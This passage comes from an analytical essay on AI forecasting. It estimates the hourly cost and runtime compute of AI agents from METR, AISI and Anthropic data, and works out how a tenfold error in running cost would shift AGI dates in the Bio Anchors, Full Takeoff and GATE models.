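The gap doesn't show that the older figures were wrong, because Cotra and Davidson were describing AI that could do almost any remote job or transform science, while the token count comes from tasks that existing agents can complete. Davidson's simulation assigns about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to AI that can do 5% of the economy's cognitive tasks. That is close to the measured figure, although he assumed 2020 algorithms.

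### Ord's hourly rates

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether AI was getting more expensive relative to people as it took on longer tasks. If an AI's tasks become three times as long and cost three times as much, its hourly rate stays the same. If they cost ten times as much, its hourly rate rises and it becomes less competitive with people, even though it is more capable.

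Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need to do that task. He took the data from a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending. Human engineers cost at least $120 an hour, however long the task. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest, and beyond it extra spending adds less and less to the time horizon.

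| Model | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau starts |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

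He also warned that the true costs could be several times lower, because METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older model, o1. The chart also covered only a few models.

A more serious problem is that dividing a spending limit by a time horizon can overstate the typical hourly cost. Suppose a model may spend up to $240 on each task, but solves most two-hour tasks for $5 and needs the full $240 only for a few eight-hour tasks. Solving those long tasks still raises its time horizon, perhaps to two hours. Ord's method would then give $120 an hour, although a typical two-hour task cost only $2.50 an hour. His higher figures are therefore better read as upper limits. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate that the AIs in METR's tests were on average five to ten times cheaper than people also suggests that the typical cost was much lower.

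### Scores that rise with the budget

A runtime requirement treats an AI's ability and running cost as fixed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead describes ability as a curve in which a model solves more and harder tasks as its budget grows.

In the technical paper behind this work, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers, and it summarised its earlier work whenever its context grew too long. The researchers ran every task five times under each set of conditions.

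Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's own cybersecurity set became solvable only at 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more than older ones from large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose twentyfold and the horizon sevenfold, so the token limit per hour of horizon nearly tripled. As with Ord's figures, these are limits, not the average number of tokens used. A forecaster who wanted a single runtime requirement for such a model would have to specify which tasks it was doing and how often it had to succeed.

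Extra computation doesn't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In one version of the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was correct. They found that this feedback mattered most on difficult academic questions and one set of software tasks. Employers rarely have a free and perfect way to check answers, so some of these gains would cost them more than they did in the experiment.

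Large token budgets can be cheap. According to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of an earlier AISI study, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. If $60 bought all 50 million tokens, the price was $1.20 per million. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At that price, 30 million tokens would cost $36, or $1.80 for each hour the expert would need, not counting failed attempts.

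It isn't clear whether the hourly cost rises as tasks get longer. AISI reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens, and the hourly cost would stay level or fall. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. By those figures, an hour's work would need about a thousand times as many tokens as a minute's, though it is only 60 times as long, and the hourly cost would rise steeply. The two descriptions seem incompatible, and AISI had not yet published the full analysis.

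### The budget at which people become cheaper

Spending more also raises the question of when a company should hire a person instead of an agent. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder notes that most of this time went into ideas that didn't work, so the $2,500 already includes the cost of failed attempts.

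METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2%, after which a person would have been the better choice.

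Whether an agent is cheaper than an engineer in this contest therefore depends on how much improvement the buyer wants. The same agent can be cheaper for a 1% improvement but more expensive for a 5% improvement.

In most runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to more chips than they used efficiently. If experiments account for $8,000 of a $10,000 run, making the model ten times cheaper saves only $1,800. A forecast that counts only the computation needed to run AI researchers could therefore miss most of the cost of their research.

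### $100,000 for one discovery

An unusually hard task can cost far more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's usage prices.

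That is nearly $1,700 per hour of elapsed time, but several agents were working together, so it isn't the price of an hour of human-equivalent work. For $100,000, a company could hire an expert at $150 an hour for about four months. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, so the AI may well have been the cheaper way to find it, though nobody knows how long a person given the same task would have taken.

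A second project cost about the same and found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The agents wrote a billion tokens in roughly a week, or about 1,700 a second. If each token took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP, the project used between 2 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, not counting the text the agents read. A team of agents can use about as much computation per second as Carlsmith estimates for the brain, even if each agent uses only a hundredth of that.

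These projects fit Davidson's caveat that the first AI able to do something valuable may be very expensive to run. The expense didn't prevent the discovery, because someone only has to find a flaw once. The same expense would matter much more for work an employer needs every day. The $100,000 excludes Anthropic's less successful searches, some of which produced only small improvements on other ciphers.

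### Cheaper results and more expensive chips

A high price for a first success may not last long. Epoch AI measured price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. At those rates, o3's $350 an hour would fall to between $39 and 39 cents within a year.

Buyers don't necessarily spend less, because they move on to better models and harder tasks. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, cites research by Gundlach and colleagues that found a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which over an eight-hour day is $37.50 an hour on top of salary.

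The cost of renting a given chip rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100 as demand for Claude and for open models grew. Digital Citizen put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 later in the year. The rent should have fallen by about a quarter over a full year under Cotra's assumption that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years.

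The newer B200 also became more expensive, though sources disagree about how much. An index quoted by Tunguz (2026) rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring, but Digital Citizen gives a price of almost $5 in January. There is also no single market price, and Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found H100s on offer in November for about $2 to $12 an hour.

A rise from $2 to $3 increases the running cost by half, which is small compared with even a ninefold annual fall in the price of a given result. The rise matters more for work that only the newest and largest models can do, because buyers can't yet switch to a cheaper model.

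Chips also became better suited to running agents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agent capacity had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

The difference arises because agents also need memory and communication between chips, which Epoch AI's index covers. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI hardware, explains that an agent returns to the same long text at every step and often writes only a few hundred tokens, so performance depends heavily on how well the system stores and retrieves what it has already processed. Forkast reports that in Artificial Analysis's test, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips served about 91,500 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. The GB300 figure works out to about 11 watts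 per agent.

### What the bills leave out

A price per attempt understates the cost of work when some attempts fail. METR describes a measure called "cost-of-pass", which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If someone also has to check every attempt, the formula becomes:

Cost per usable result = (cost of attempt + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success

Suppose an hour-long task costs $40 when a person does it. An AI attempts it for $10 and succeeds half the time, and a person needs half an hour to check each result. Each usable result then costs ($10 + $20) ÷ 0.5 = $60. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $42, which is still more than the person's $40. If it also succeeds nine times out of ten, the cost falls to about $23. When checking makes up most of the cost, greater reliability saves more than cheaper computation.

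The formula assumes that each retry gives the AI a fresh chance of success, which often isn't true. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always fails raises the cost without producing a success.

Checking an AI's work can also take longer than the work itself. Anthropic says its agents found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Several hundred hours went into checking the result and writing it up. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000, nearly half of the roughly $100,000 spent on the AI. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it.

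Most jobs are also messier than the tasks in these tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed didn't know the projects beforehand. An employee who knows the codebase might need only 40 minutes for a task that took them two hours. The AI's cost per hour of that employee's work would then be three times the measured figure.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that starting again seemed easier. The tokens may have cost very little, but the employer would have paid for the feedback and then for a person to write the article anyway. Models improved considerably over the following months, but none of the six that Epoch AI tested on its own work in November 2026, including Claude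 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees. For work that no model can yet do well enough, a low price per token is a poor guide to what replacing the employee would cost.

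## What a tenfold change in running cost does to the forecast date

Estimates of the computation behind an hour of AI work differ by factors of ten or more, so a forecaster could easily be wrong by that much. If a human-equivalent worker needs ten times more runtime compute than Cotra assumed, the central date in Bio Anchors becomes six or seven years later. But the same error doesn't change the date if a forecaster expects AI to be far cheaper than people and expects there to be more than enough chips to run it.

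The error can make the training run bigger, raise the hourly cost or reduce the number of AI workers. When a milestone includes conditions on capability, price and quantity, AI reaches it only when it has met all of them:

Forecast date = latest of (AI can do the work, AI costs no more than the wage, there are enough chips)

The total delay is therefore not the sum of the individual delays. An error in the assumed running cost changes the forecast date only if it affects whichever condition AI meets last. The calculations below are new but use the forecasters' published inputs.

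### If training also takes more compute

In Bio Anchors, the runtime figure enters the training formula, F × H × K × P^α, twice, because Cotra tied the number of parameters to it. With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase works through the formula as follows:

1. F, the computation per subjective second, rises tenfold.
2. P, the number of parameters, also rises tenfold, so the model needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many data points.
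3. Training therefore takes 10 × 6.3 = 63 times as much compute, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude.

The delay depends on how quickly developers can increase effective training compute. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Better algorithms add another 0.12 if they halve the compute required every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range. Doubling spending every two years adds 0.15. The total is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so a 63-fold increase takes 4.6 years.

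Once Cotra's spending trend reaches its cap, spending grows by only 3% a year, according to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy. Total growth then falls to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and the delay rises to 7.1 years. The delay would be longer still if algorithms had by then reached Cotra's limit on their improvement.

| Growth in effective training compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Delay, neural network anchors | Delay, genome anchor |
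|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends, after the spending cap | 0.25 | 7.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Cotra's trends, before the cap | 0.39 | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Growth in Crox's update to Davidson's model, about 12-fold a year | 1.08 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

The genome anchor moves less because its parameter count comes from human DNA and stays the same, so training takes only ten times as much compute. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't move.

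Weighted by Cotra's probabilities, the average increase is (65% × 1.8 + 10% × 1) ÷ 90%, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. After the cap, an increase of that size takes 5.6 years. The median probably moves by slightly more than 5.6 years, because the two anchors that do not change are at the extremes and have little influence on the middle of the distribution. Cotra's median of 2052 would therefore become about 2058 or 2059. A tenfold fall in the runtime figure would bring it forward to about 2045 or 2046.

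A price condition still wouldn't matter at these dates. On Cotra's price trend, an hour of work costs about 5 cents in 2052. With the higher runtime requirement, it costs only about 7 cents in 2059, because chips become seven times cheaper during the delay.

The link between runtime compute and parameters is only a rough pattern in existing networks. Cotra notes that a program can do a lot of computation with few learned parameters, and gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Similarly, a model that reasons for ten times as long needs ten times the runtime compute but no more parameters. If it also reasons for that long during training, training takes ten times as much compute, as with the genome anchor. If it does so only when someone uses it, training compute hardly changes.

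### If only the hourly cost rises

Suppose the training date stays the same and the milestone requires price parity. A tenfold increase in cost takes log₂(10), or 3.3, halvings to reverse:

Delay = 3.3 × time for the running cost to halve

This full delay applies if AI costs at least as much as a person when it first becomes able to do the work.

| What makes running AI cheaper | Halving time | Full delay |
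|---|---|---|
| Chips only, Davidson's rate | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |
| Chips only, Cotra's rate | 2.5 years | 8.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms, Davidson's rates | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| Chips and algorithms, GATE's starting rates | 10 months | 2.9 years |
| Everything, 9-fold a year | 3.8 months | 1 year |
| Everything, 50-fold a year | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| Everything, 900-fold a year | 1.2 months | 4 months |

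The GATE row uses rates from Epoch AI's documentation, which has chip efficiency doubling about every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency about every 16 months. The last three rows use Epoch AI's measurements of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen.

The top two rows look too pessimistic because they include no savings in running costs from better algorithms. The bottom rows are probably too optimistic for most jobs, because developers can make a model cheap to run on a benchmark without making it cheap to run on the messier work an employer needs. A delay of one to five years seems a reasonable guess for an AI that starts out more expensive than a person.

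If AI starts out cheaper than a person, some or all of the delay disappears. The next table assumes a wage of $40 an hour.

| Cost per hour when AI can first do the work | Delay if the cost is ten times higher | Time gained if it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | None | None |
| $10 | 1.3 halvings | None |
| $40 | 3.3 halvings | None |
| $100 | 3.3 halvings | 1.3 halvings |
| $400 | 3.3 halvings | 3.3 halvings |

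A tenfold rise in running cost doesn't delay the forecast date if AI already costs less than a tenth of the human wage. A tenfold fall doesn't bring the date forward if AI already costs less than the wage, because employers are then waiting for AI to become capable enough. A tenfold error in the assumed running cost can therefore move the date by years or have no effect, depending on its direction.

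With Davidson's inputs, an hour of AGI work in 2030 would cost about $105 if only chips had improved. The cost would fall to $40 in 2034, or around 2045 if the runtime requirement were ten times higher. If better algorithms also reduced the running cost, the hour would cost $20 in 2030. A tenfold higher runtime requirement would raise that to $200, and price parity would come three and a half years after AGI.

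A tenfold increase in running cost would delay Davidson's median date of 2043 by 1.6 years if only chips get cheaper, and not at all if algorithms also improve. It also wouldn't affect the hour-long software tasks that agents could already do for about 60 cents in 2026, because $6 is still far below an engineer's hourly wage.

### If there are too few chips

A tenfold increase in the runtime requirement also cuts the number of AI workers to a tenth. If chips were already scarce, the delay is the time it takes for capacity to grow tenfold:

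Delay in years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A tenfold rise in running cost delays the forecast date by 1.5 years if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for running agents, and by 2.4 years if it grows 2.6-fold, the rate for raw computing power. These delays are shorter than most of those based on price because capacity grows when manufacturers make more chips as well as better ones.

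In January 2026 the world's chips could have supported about 220 million digital workers if they had all run GPT-5 as OpenAI's did. Suppose an AI with the same runtime requirement could do all 3 billion jobs.

| Runtime requirement | Digital workers in January 2026 | Wait for 3 billion, 4.6-fold growth | Wait for 3 billion, 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as high | 2.2 billion | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |
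| Same as GPT-5's | 220 million | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Ten times higher | 22 million | 3.2 years | 5.1 years |

A tenfold fall in running cost shortens the wait by the full 1.5 or 2.4 years here because the original chip shortage was more than tenfold. If the shortage had been only threefold, a threefold fall would have ended the wait, and any further fall would have saved no time. Estimates of longer waits are less reliable because they assume that rapid growth continues for years. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would grow about 2,000-fold in five years.

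The result is different for a milestone that covers only AI research. A runtime requirement ten times higher would have cut the number of digital workers OpenAI could run in late 2025 from 7 million to 700,000. That is still far more than the 10,000 or so people at the leading laboratories, so a shortage of chips would not have delayed the milestone.

### What these calculations leave out

These estimates hold investment fixed, but companies build data centres because they expect to make money from them. If an AI that replaces a $40-an-hour worker runs on one chip, an employer could pay up to $40 an hour for that chip. If it needs ten chips, the employer could pay at most $4 an hour for each, $1 more than the rent of an H100 in 2026. At 20 chips, the limit would be $2, which is less than the rent. A higher runtime requirement could therefore slow the growth in capacity as well as increase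 the capacity needed, making the delay longer than the formula gives.

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists the lack of incentives to invest as one of the Full Takeoff Model's limitations. In GATE, the planner does respond to returns, and if automating a task came to require more compute, it would also move compute towards that task.

Using a single wage also hides how a tenfold increase in running cost stretches automation out, with little delay for the best-paid work and a long one for the worst-paid. Suppose AI becomes able to do three jobs, which pay $150, $40 and $5 an hour, and its cost then halves every ten months. If AI costs $20 an hour at first, it undercuts the two better-paid workers immediately and the third after 1.7 years. If it costs $200, it undercuts the first worker after four months, the second after two years and the third after 4.4 years. Wages may also change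 in the meantime, as Restrepo's analysis implies.

Developers can use the training–runtime trade-off to shorten the delay from a high hourly cost, by training a smaller model for longer. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE estimates that this could cut running compute by about a factor of ten, just enough to cancel a tenfold increase in running cost. If that took ten times as much training compute, developers could afford it after 2.6 to 3.9 years on Cotra's trends, whereas cheaper chips would take 8.3 years to offset the same increase. But a developer that had already trained its model this way couldn't make the saving again.

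The trade-off can also create a delay where there would otherwise be none. Davidson estimates in the summary for Open Philanthropy that by the time anyone trains AGI, there will be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies. If each copy took ten times as much compute to run, there would still be enough for a trillion, or hundreds for every human worker. But developers would have less spare compute that they could use to automate work before training a full AGI.

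In Davidson's example, a training run a hundred times too small produces an AI that needs a hundred times as much compute to run. Chips that could run 100 billion full AGIs can then do the work of only 1 billion. Raising the runtime requirement tenfold reduces the figure to 100 million.

The resulting delay is fairly short. Suppose the largest training run and the compute available for running AIs both triple every year, and each tripling of training compute cuts the compute needed to run each AI worker to a third. The number of workers then rises ninefold a year, so making up a tenfold shortfall takes about one year. If the trade-off between training and running compute has a limit, the delay could be shorter or disappear.

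### Comparison with the models' other inputs

Published sensitivity results give little direct evidence about the runtime requirement. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy ranks the seven inputs that most affect the length of takeoff, and the runtime requirement is not among them. The seventh is the limit on how far longer thinking can replace training. But the ranking covers effects on the time between partial and full automation, not on the date of either, so an input that delayed both equally would rank low.

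For GATE, Epoch AI names the training requirement, the range of training compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research as the most important inputs. It bases this judgement on experience with the model and says in the documentation that a proper sensitivity analysis is still to come. Users can change the runtime settings in the online version, but Epoch AI warns that the program that solves the model becomes unreliable for some combinations of inputs. A small shift in the date might therefore come from an error in the solution.

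There are better published figures for the training requirement. Davidson compared the dates from Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model at three levels:

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

Each tenfold increase in the training compute requirement delays the forecast date by 2.3 to 4 years in Bio Anchors and by about 2 years in the Full Takeoff Model. These figures aren't fully comparable, because Davidson also widened the gap between partial and full automation as the training requirement rose.

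By these figures, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude should delay the Bio Anchors date by roughly 4 to 7 years, which agrees with the 4.6 and 7.1 years first calculated from Cotra's trends. In the Full Takeoff Model, the delay should be only about three and a half years, because AI speeds up research along the way. This estimate assumes that the higher runtime requirement also makes training more expensive, which Davidson's simulation doesn't assume automatically.

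Uncertainty about the training requirement is also much wider than a factor of ten. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033. A fair comparison would also vary the runtime requirement over its whole plausible range. Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a hundredfold on either side of the central estimate, as do GATE's ranges for its runtime settings. A hundredfold error doubles the full delays to 3–5 years for a shortage of chips and about 14 years for the neural network anchors after the spending cap, so they are no longer small compared with the effect of uncertainty about training.

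Faster algorithmic progress has a comparable effect. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Crox's update to the model's inputs, which included faster algorithmic progress, brought the date forward to 2030.

Faster progress in algorithms also makes the other errors matter less. The 63-fold increase in training compute delays the Bio Anchors forecast by seven years at Cotra's later growth rate, but by 20 months at the rate in Crox's update. The delay from a higher hourly cost also shrinks if better algorithms make models cheaper to run. A forecaster who expects algorithms to keep improving quickly, for both training and running models, can therefore tolerate a much larger error in the runtime requirement than one who expects most of the gains to come from chips.
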